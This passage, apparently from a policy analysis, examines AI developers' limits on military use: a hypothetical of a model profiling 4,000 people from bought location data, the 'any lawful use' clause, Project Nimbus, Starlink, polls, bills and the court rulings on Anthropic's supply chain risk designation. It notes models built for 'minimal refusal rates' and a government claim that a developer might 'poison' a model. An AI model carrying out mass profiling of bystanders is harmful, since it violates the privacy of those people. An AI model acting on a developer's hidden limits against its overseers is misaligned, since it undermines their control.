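3. List the other places that each person visits regularly, write a one-page profile and rank the profiles by how suspicious they look.

An analyst reads the top 20 and finds two worth pursuing. Most of the other profiles describe dockworkers, joggers and people who live nearby, along with their clinics, churches and union meetings. The model can write all 4,000 profiles overnight. Writing them by hand, at half an hour each, would take one person 2,000 hours, about a year's work, and no office would spend that on two leads.

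Under the agencies' reading of the law, the officers didn't need a warrant because they bought the data, or a surveillance order because they didn't intercept anything. Protecting a base is an authorised mission, although the Department's rules call for senior approval when a collection holds a lot of sensitive data about Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars the military from enforcing civilian law, doesn't apply because the officers didn't arrest anyone. A court might read *Carpenter* differently, but people could sue only if they learned of the search.

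Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier has no grounds to object. Google's statement wouldn't rule out the search, because an analyst oversaw the work. OpenAI's revised terms forbid deliberate tracking of Americans with bought data, but the Department could say it was looking for foreign agents and the Americans turned up incidentally. Anthropic's ban is the most likely to cover the search, though the two sides could dispute whether 4,000 profiles count as "mass" surveillance.

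The officers can fairly argue that foreign spies can buy the same data, so it would be odd if the people guarding the base couldn't look at it. But that is a better reason to check who loiters by the fence than to profile all 4,000. In the past, a shortage of staff limited such searches more than the law did. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that its staff had searched its American location data five times in two and a half years.

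In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies buying such data, but the Senate did not pass the bill. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether the Department uses AI to analyse purchased data, and whether the eight classified agreements allow incidental surveillance.

### Why suppliers accept the clause

Suppliers mostly say that soldiers deserve the best tools. Microsoft's Brad Smith wrote in October 2018 that the people who defend the country should have "access to the nation's best technology". Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors in 2020 that if a country sends people into danger, his company has "a duty to give them what they need to do their job". When Oracle (2026) announced its classified agreement, it said that soldiers "require the most advanced AI capabilities".

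This is a good argument against full refusal but a weaker one against use limits, since an army can have the best model and still not use it for everything. Shortly before the Department dropped Claude, one of its officials told Axios that the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. The Department could reply that a tool with a supplier's conditions isn't the best one for a war, because the conditions might restrict its use at the worst moment.

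Suppliers also doubt that they can judge military operations. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, wrote during the Anthropic dispute that even a term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" is a moral minefield, because somebody has to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Karp made a broader point to investors, that Silicon Valley's engineers "do not know more about how society should be organized". (Palantir does judge its customers, and has said it won't work with the Chinese Communist Party.)

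Luckey is right that a company in California can't tell whether a particular strike is justified. A company that sets a limit in advance doesn't have to judge each strike, though it and the customer may still disagree about what the wording covers. Deferring to the customer on reliability is harder to justify, because the developer usually knows more about its model's faults and, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, many claims about how well military AI works "remain untested".

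Some suppliers say they gain influence by being useful. Smith made this argument when he defended Microsoft's bid for the JEDI contract, writing, "We are not going to withdraw from the future." Luckey and his co-founder Trae Stephens argued in the *Washington Post* in 2018 that technology companies wanting peace should stand with the American military.

Useful suppliers do gain influence. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth chose Elon Musk, Luckey and the politician Newt Gingrich to co-direct Project Meridian, a study of which future technologies the military needs. Emil Michael is in charge of setting it up. Musk and Luckey, who sell AI and weapons to the Pentagon, will therefore help decide which technologies it needs. They could use that position to argue for better safeguards, but they also have a strong interest in larger orders.

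A supplier without use limits can still make a weapon safer through its design. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track a target on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The supplier and the military wanted the same thing here, whereas the "any lawful use" clause matters when they want different things.

### Dow Chemical and napalm

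Dow Chemical defended the same position in the 1960s. From 1965 it made napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks to skin and burns, for American forces in Vietnam. Napalm made up less than 1% of Dow's sales. Students across the country protested against the company's campus recruiters, and Dow answered that it was "a supplier of goods to the Defense Department and not a policy maker", and that "simple good citizenship" required it to supply what the military needed.

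Critics compared Dow to the German companies that had supplied the Nazis. Herbert Doan, Dow's president, rejected the comparison, saying that America's leaders were honest and answered to voters. He added that Dow would stop supporting the government if despots took it over. Dow's condition therefore concerned who governed, not how its products were used. A company that reasons this way has to keep asking whether the government still deserves its trust, which is probably no easier than judging a weapon.

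In 1968 a group of doctors who owned a few Dow shares asked for a shareholder vote on selling napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that they wouldn't use it on people. Dow refused to hold the vote, and the doctors went to court. In 1970 a federal appeals court largely took their side. The judges noted signs that Dow's managers had kept making napalm despite the damage to the business because they thought it was morally and politically right. If so, the managers were acting on conviction as much as the protesters were.

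Dow's shareholders did not vote on the proposal until 1971, when fewer than 3% of the votes supported it. By then the vote made no difference, because Dow had lost the contract to another manufacturer in 1969 and American aircraft were still dropping napalm.

### What the released contracts show

AI developers would find it harder than Dow did to say that they only supply goods. Under the contracts released to The Intercept in September 2026, all four developers advise the Department on AI as well as supplying the technology. Google also agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible use.

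The Pentagon also hoped that the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI announced later, since both had signed contracts with that wording. The phrase is too broad to prove her point, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck. But the wording does weaken the claim that suppliers should not judge operations, since the Pentagon was paying them for advice on how to use AI in its operations.

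The Department wanted this refinement to extend to models that rarely decline requests. One document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", The Intercept reported. The Department had a practical reason to ask, since a targeting officer cannot use a model that refuses to help with targeting. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when reporters asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, which is sensible for a product offered to the public.

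Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute interprets the phrase to mean few or no safeguards. OpenAI and the Department say it came from a rejected draft, but neither has released the text they say replaced it. The papers also include a signed form from 6 February in which OpenAI accepted a version of the contract with the same number. Refusals matter more under an "any lawful use" clause than under Anthropic's terms, because a supplier that has given up its contractual limits can restrict use mainly through how it trains its model and what it filters.

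### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up even more in Israel. They won the Project Nimbus cloud contract in 2021, and an Israeli finance ministry lawyer said that year that its terms would not let them shut down services in response to a boycott. In October 2025 the Guardian, again working with +972 and Local Call, reported from leaked ministry documents that the companies cannot restrict how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service. It also reported that they could face financial penalties and a lawsuit if they cut off access.

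An American supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause may still be able to end the contract, but under the reported Nimbus terms, Google and Amazon can't end theirs over the Israeli government's conduct. Israeli law also largely defines which uses are permitted, so the contract would allow a practice that is legal in Israel even if a foreign court thought it illegal.

The Guardian also described a secret signal for cases where a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel. The company would send the Israeli government a payment whose amount matched the telephone code of the court's country, for example 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). Google and Amazon deny evading any legal obligation.

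Before Google signed the Nimbus contract, a consultancy it had hired advised it to keep its AI tools from the Israeli military, according to internal files that journalists obtained. Microsoft also bid for Nimbus and lost, reportedly in part because it would not accept some of Israel's demands. Four years later, Microsoft was able to cut off Unit 8200.

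## Whether a supplier's limits are undemocratic

Under the reported Nimbus terms, Israel's government alone decides how to use the cloud services it buys from Google and Amazon. Some American officials and defence executives think every elected government should have this power, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. If they are right, Anthropic's two bans were illegitimate, however sensible, and so is any other use limit stricter than the law.

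### The argument from democratic authority

In February 2026 Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon wouldn't let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Palmer Luckey made the same case to the New York Post, saying that these decisions must stay "in the hands of the people" and that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond the law in choosing their customers wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026).

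Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country uses force.
2. A supplier that limits what the military may do with its product takes part of that decision.
3. The supplier's managers answer to nobody the public elects.
4. So the supplier's limits are illegitimate.

Luckey applies this argument to refusal as well as to limits. He said Google's withdrawal from Project Maven pointed to a world in which Silicon Valley's executives had more power over foreign policy than the president. Maven has since grown without Google, which doesn't support his claim.

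Amodei has said that elected leaders should decide how the country uses force, and hardly anyone disputes this. The disagreement is about whether a supplier's limit takes that decision away from them.

### Is declining to sell a way of governing?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, sympathises with both sides. He thinks that the military must control its own tools, and that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions. But he also writes that "neither side gets to conscript the other", meaning that companies may decide whom to serve and on what terms, and the government may take its business elsewhere.

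The maker of a fighter jet tells the air force how fast the jet can fly and how much it can carry. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, points out that contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely set operating limits, and sees no reason to exempt AI. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons is partly a limit of this sort, since its main reason was that the models aren't reliable enough. The ban on mass surveillance is closer to choosing the military's missions, because Anthropic feared that Claude would do the work too well, so that ban needs a better justification.

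A limit in a contract also needs the government's agreement. The Department used its own versions of Claude from March 2025 under terms that included both bans, so officials of an elected government had accepted them. When the Department no longer accepted them, it bought from other companies. On this view, a supplier proposes limits and the public's representatives decide whether to accept them.

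In a related reply, Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, accepts that a government may reasonably prefer suppliers who are easier to work with, and says most people would not have objected if the Department had simply ended the contract. But he thinks Luckey confuses believing in democracy with doing whatever an elected government wants. He argues that being free to turn down work for the state is part of living in a democracy, and names China and North Korea as places where people can't. Luckey wanted more than a change of supplier. He backed the supply chain risk designation and told Axios that he would have acted more forcefully.

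All this assumes that the government can turn to another supplier. But the Department needed months to replace Claude in classified work, and until then it could not simply turn down Anthropic's offer. The harder a supplier is to replace, the more its terms work like rules. If a supplier is easy to replace, its limits are less effective but also less of a threat to democracy.

### Who speaks for the public when Congress is silent

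Michael's standard was "what Congress has passed". He could point to laws on surveillance, but on autonomous weapons he pointed to the Department's own regulations, which it can rewrite. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" of its model in weapons therefore defers mostly to the Department.

There is a good case for deferring to the Department. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary with the Senate's approval. Congress funds the Department and can overrule it, so Congress's silence may mean that it is content. Hegseth therefore has a much better claim to speak for the public than Amodei has. A military also can't wait for a new statute each time it wants a new weapon.

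But a secretary's power to choose what to buy doesn't include the power to make someone sell. Gizmodo reported that Luckey defended the government's power over companies by citing President Truman's order to take over the railways. When Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president acts in a "zone of twilight", where his authority is uncertain, when Congress has neither granted nor denied a power. The Defense Production Act does grant some power to compel suppliers, so Hegseth's threat to use it had at least some basis in a statute.

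In 2024 the House voted to stop agencies from buying Americans' data, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A company that refuses to analyse such data is siding with one elected chamber against the executive, so its refusal is hard to call undemocratic. The company is not obeying a law, however, because the House can't make one alone.

To test whether people hold these views consistently, Rozenshtein imagines that xAI refuses to let an ordinary administration in 2029 use Grok for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the new president should be free to drop xAI. People who defend Anthropic's right to set terms should also accept xAI's, and should let the government drop either company. Some of Anthropic's admirers may find they liked its limits only because they agreed with them.

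### Limits set in advance, and Starlink in Ukraine

If officials know a supplier's rule before they sign, they can plan around it or buy something else. A supplier that decides in the middle of an operation whether its product can be used is making a military decision. Michael was warning about that kind of supplier in his story about a missile two minutes away, but the story didn't describe Anthropic very well, because the company had no means of switching Claude off.

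SpaceX did have such a switch. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian army came to depend on Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats steered over Starlink towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection before they arrived. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) at first said that Musk had told his engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there was already off and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

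This case is difficult because the limit existed in advance, but the Ukrainians evidently didn't know about it, or didn't know how far it reached, so for them it worked as a veto. The important question is therefore whether the customer knows of a limit in time to plan, since a customer gets no more warning from a secret rule than from a sudden decision.

Luckey's principle gives little guidance here. Ukraine's elected government was defending its own territory, but it was not SpaceX's government. Musk later said he would have turned the service on if President Biden had ordered it, which is the deference Luckey asks for. Biden gave no such order, so a businessman made the decision. Musk may have been right to worry about escalation, but nobody had given him the job of judging the risk.

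Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown later in September 2022, in areas of southern Ukraine where Ukrainian troops were advancing, and that soldiers suddenly lost contact with their drones. SpaceX disputed the report. If the report is accurate, the shutdown was a much clearer abuse, since the soldiers had been using the service and had no warning.

SpaceX now owns xAI, which accepted the Department's "all lawful" standard and so gives up more control on paper than Anthropic did. But a company that runs a service can interrupt it whatever the contract says, which it can't do once it has handed over the software. People who fear unelected executives therefore have more reason to worry about who can shut off the service than about written limits. President Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that suppliers can't block or disable AI that soldiers depend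 on. That is sensible as a precaution against another case like Starlink, but it makes less sense as a reason to forbid written limits that officials have read and accepted.

OpenAI's filters fall between the two. OpenAI sets them in advance, but an officer may not learn what they block until they block a request. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting the Department test the filters on sample requests and giving notice before changing them.

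### The argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, agrees with Luckey but also makes an argument that doesn't depend on believing in democracy. His article *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that no government would let a private company own nuclear weapons and dictate terms to its military. If the comparison is fair, Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he concedes that the models of early 2026 were nowhere near as powerful as nuclear weapons.

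*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, argues that AI companies ironically strengthened the state's claim to control their technology by comparing it to nuclear weapons for years.

Wiblin objects that Thompson goes from predicting what a powerful government will do to telling people to accept it. He also doubts that this fear explains the Department's behaviour. A government afraid of private companies with nuclear-scale technology would worry about all of them and ask Congress for new laws. The Department instead punished one company over a contract and signed up its rivals.

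Wiblin is persuasive about the Department's motives, but he admits that Thompson's general argument probably makes sense. If AI does become that powerful, the case for public control will be strong, and it will apply equally to xAI, OpenAI and a developer that has never sold to the military, because signing an "any lawful use" clause doesn't make a company less powerful. Thompson's argument therefore supports regulating the industry much better than it supports the Department's contract terms.

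### Critics who trust neither side

Sharon Strover, a communication scholar at the University of Texas, sees "no real hero here". In *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* (Strover, 2026), she notes that Anthropic had already tied Claude to the products of Palantir, a company deeply involved in surveillance, and that American police forces and agencies watch people extensively without Claude.

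David Gantt, a law student at Harvard, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the supply chain risk designation a brazen abuse of power. But he thinks the limits weren't Anthropic's to set, and in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026) he calls the practice "reverse regulation". A new chief executive or board could drop the limits, and Anthropic filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, so shareholders' interest in profit may weigh against keeping them. Gantt also worries about secrecy, because if the Department had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect quietly, and voters would have learned nothing about how their government wanted to use AI.

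The timing partly supports him. Anthropic's bans were in force for months with little attention from Congress, whereas senators introduced six bills on military AI within four months of the public row. But Anthropic's refusal to give up its limits started the row, and the public would have been just as uninformed if the company had agreed to every use.

Gilad Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* distinguishes transparency from legitimacy. Abiri praises Anthropic for explaining its values in detail, but an explanation doesn't make a company accountable to the people its decisions affect. Technology writer John Gruber thinks Thompson makes a good case against rule by corporations, but adds that Congress has been missing from the affair (Gruber, 2026).

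### Five tests of legitimacy

Five tests make the idea of democratic legitimacy easier to apply to the developer's choices:

- Authorisation: someone with a public mandate approved the decision, by a law or through an office that the law gives this power.
- Accountability: the public can tell who decided and can remove or punish them.
- Openness: people can find out what the rule is and why it exists.
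- Reversibility: a later government can change the decision without enormous cost.
- Room for dissent: people who disagree can argue against the decision or decline to take part without ruinous penalties.

| Test | Full refusal | Conditional participation | Unconditional supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Not needed while others will sell | Yes, if officials accept the limits | Strong where Congress has legislated, weaker where only the Department has |
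| Accountability | Clear, since the government alone decides what to do | Blurred, since each side can blame the other | Clear in principle |
| Openness | Good if the developer publishes its policy | Good for published limits, poor for classified terms | Poor so far |
| Reversibility | Easy unless most developers refuse | Easy if another supplier is ready | Easy, since a new government can add limits |
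| Room for dissent | Good | Good if the government merely changes supplier | Poor if every supplier must accept the clause |

Unconditional supply does best on accountability, the test Luckey and Michael care about most. If a strike goes wrong, officials can't blame the supplier's rules. But the public can hold officials to account only if it knows what they have done, and the Department has published almost nothing about its classified agreements. Legislators have had to rely on leaks to learn what Google's model is allowed to do.

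Conditional participation does worst on accountability, because a secretary could blame a supplier's limit for a failed mission, and a supplier could blame the secretary for a breach it had no way to detect. Publishing the limits would largely solve this. The Department could also record each time a limit stopped it from acting, so that Congress could judge whether the limit was worth keeping.

Full refusal passes most of the tests easily, but only because the government can buy elsewhere. If every leading developer refused at once, a handful of company boards would leave an elected government to fight without a tool its enemy had, perhaps in a war that most voters supported. Something similar happened when all 25 approved makers of execution drugs refused to supply them for a punishment that elected state legislatures had authorised.

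Rawls thought that widespread refusal to serve could properly stop an unjust war, but he was thinking of large numbers of citizens who each judge the war for themselves. Five chief executives who reach the same conclusion may be right, but they don't represent anyone in the way that a hundred thousand conscripts do. Companies that agreed among themselves to refuse might also break antitrust law, which restricts joint boycotts by competitors.

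A government facing such a refusal could still use models that anyone can download, pay to train its own, or ask Congress for a law giving it clearer power to compel the companies. As long as Congress can overrule the companies, a general refusal forces a public decision but does not determine the outcome. A company that kept refusing after Congress passed such a law would be defying a democratic decision, and would need a far stronger reason than it needs to turn down a contract.

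### What the public thinks

Wiblin cites a poll to challenge the argument that a supplier's limits are undemocratic. If Americans want companies to be able to restrict military AI, he asks, is it so democratic to deny them that?

Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,563 American adult citizens on 6–9 March, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Asked which of two statements came closest to their views, 44% chose the one that would let AI companies limit what the military does with their tools, and 25% chose the one that would let the military use AI "any way it wants". Another 32% were not sure.

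The poll's phrase "any way it wants" probably helped the companies, because the Department was asking for any lawful use, which sounds more reasonable. The poll also had no option for people who thought Congress should decide. Opinion split along party lines, with Democrats backing the companies by 64% to 10% and Republicans backing the military by 47% to 24% (YouGov, 2026). Many respondents may have been judging the Trump administration rather than the principle, and the figures could reverse if xAI set limits on a Democratic president.

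Two other American polls also found more support than opposition for company limits. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 adults on 25 February for the think tank where Castro works. In that poll, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 14% trusted AI companies most to make decisions about AI, the same share as trusted the military most. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted, with 22%.

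Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group behind the "five-second rule", asked 2,200 adults what the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 41% said the government should negotiate limits, 16% said it should ban the company from doing business in the country, 12% said it should make the company allow those uses, and 31% were unsure. The poll didn't offer the option of buying from another supplier, which Rozenshtein, Castro and Wiblin all consider fair.

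The widest survey is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of the uses didn't involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

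People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous system lowest, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The system described was defensive, and an attacking one would probably have scored lower. Respondents who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of every kind of use. Moral opposition to machines that kill predicted people's views of the autonomous weapon but hardly affected their views of the six uses as a whole.

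These results give some support to where Anthropic draws its line on weapons, and less to critics such as Dorsey and colleagues, who want language models kept out of targeting altogether. But Jungherr and colleagues asked about uses of AI, not about who should decide on them. Someone could dislike autonomous weapons and still think banning them was the government's job.

These polls cast doubt on the claim that Americans want their military free of suppliers' limits. But they can't authorise anything, because respondents don't have to weigh a decision's drawbacks or live with it, and most had barely heard of this dispute. The polls are also much more relevant to what a law should contain than to whether a company has the right to act without one.

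### Proposals in Congress

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for both sides. It could decide which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into the systems they sell to the military. He also argues that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get AI without limits from someone else, so only a law can survive a change of supplier or president. Anthropic has made a similar argument. When the government forced it to disable its newest models in June 2026, the company said, according to Gantt, that such limits belong in a transparent "statutory process".

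Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills that senators introduced in May and June:

- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit certain military uses and require evidence that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained human operators.
- The RAIDA Act, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set certification and testing rules for autonomous weapons that use AI.
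- Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a clear chain of command, a way for operators to shut a weapon down, and tests in realistic settings with civilians present.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review.
- Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require commanders or operators to understand the setting in which a weapon works.
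- The WARP Act, from Kelly and Tom Cotton, would make the Department study how AI affects soldiers' skills and judgement.

Slotkin's error test would require the Department to show that a system was at least as accurate as a trained person, and so would do publicly what Anthropic tried to do by contract. A supplier that objected only on grounds of reliability could then rely on a public standard, and would have little reason to object once a system met it.

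Nearly all the bills require human control, but according to Just Security, none fully defines it. This is their weak point, because an officer who approves hundreds of targets under time pressure might satisfy the wording while exercising very little judgement. Most of the bills are also unlikely to pass on their own, because Cotton is the only Republican sponsor.

Their best chance is the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved its version on 4 June. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed a version and the Senate's had been through committee. The Arms Control Association reported in July that the Senate committee's text includes the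 phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two chambers usually settle on a final text in December. If only that phrase survives, the Department will still decide what counts as appropriate.

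## Penalties for refusing, and what the courts have said

Until Congress writes rules for military AI, a developer's freedom to set its own rules depends partly on what the government can do if the developer refuses. The government can buy from another company, punish the developer or compel it to supply. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened Anthropic with "consequences". Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* took this to mean some mix of cancelling the contract, designating the company a supply chain risk and using the Defense Production Act.

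Buying from another supplier is easy to justify. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in August, wrote that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose its AI supplier. Punishing a company for refusing, or forcing it to supply, goes further because it interferes with the company's other customers or takes away its right to stop selling.

### From a cancelled contract to a boycott

The day after Amodei publicly refused the Department's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for routine work such as accounting.

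Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban, and told the court that the formal designation was much narrower. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude in their other work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

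The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that more than a hundred businesses had already contacted Anthropic in response to Hegseth's post, worried about dealing with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government submitted nothing to rebut these estimates.

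### Two laws against sabotage

A supply chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from work on them. The typical target would be a hostile company that hides a flaw or listening device in equipment the military buys. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes with similar aims but different wording.

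Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under the 2018 law, and a company has 60 days to request review, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Its challenge under the older law went to Judge Lin in California.

| | 2011 defence act (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 supply chain security act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
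|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: upheld, 2–1 |

### Essential and dangerous at once

Judge Lin thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. Using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic would have meant the company was essential to national security, while the designation meant it was a danger to national security.

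The two ideas can both be true, because a military that depends on a supplier has more to fear if it stops trusting that supplier. But that fear is a reason to stop using Claude, and it doesn't explain why anyone would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military. Other officials didn't behave as if they feared sabotage either. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

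Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic, so neither court had to decide whether it would have worked. Its best-known power lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. That power is better suited to obtaining a product the company already sells than to making it retrain a model or give up a contract term.

### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the 2011 law.

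To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and would have done the same if the company had kept quiet. Judge Lin didn't believe this. The Department had worked under the two limits for about two years and had praised Claude throughout. Nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

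The Department's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth's post. In it, he complained that Anthropic had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". At a hearing, Judge Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

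The government has more freedom to react to what its contractors say than to what the general public says, because it has to run its own operations. Judge Lin held that this freedom covers decisions about contracts but not a government-wide ban or a boycott by private firms. She added that the government would have lost even if this freedom had covered them.

On due process, Judge Lin found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard the company's reply before acting. She relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". A hearing could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic was able to disable Claude during an operation. Government lawyers later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Judge Lin noted that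 they offered no evidence that the Department's own tests would miss this.

She also held that the 2011 law is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Hegseth had not explained, as the law requires, why milder measures would fail. Under the Department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

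Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no power to order every agency to drop the company, because it had not argued the point fully enough. The Department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The September ruling for the Department

In April, three D.C. Circuit judges had already refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Department gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

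The same D.C. Circuit judges decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in September. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao joined it. President Trump appointed both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains their reasoning.

The majority started from the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. They held that this wording does not require a bad motive. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

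Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't go on using models "trapped in amber". The judges had raised the same worry at the hearing in May, where Katsas said the government might still find the model unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

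The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying each possible use of Claude by each contractor. They rejected the due process claim because the need for speed justified acting before hearing from Anthropic. The Department had sent its supporting papers on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had declined in June to reconsider. On free speech, they found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

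The strongest part of this reasoning is the point about new versions, though it applies to every developer. A rifle does not change after the army buys it, but a military that wants a current model has to keep going back to the developer, which could train its own views into the next one. Fortune (2026) reported that at the July hearing in California, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department could not evaluate them, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box. The majority could say that Anthropic's refusal showed how it might use its influence, but openly asking for a limit is no sign that a company would insert one in secret.

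Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as meaning deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She believed Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

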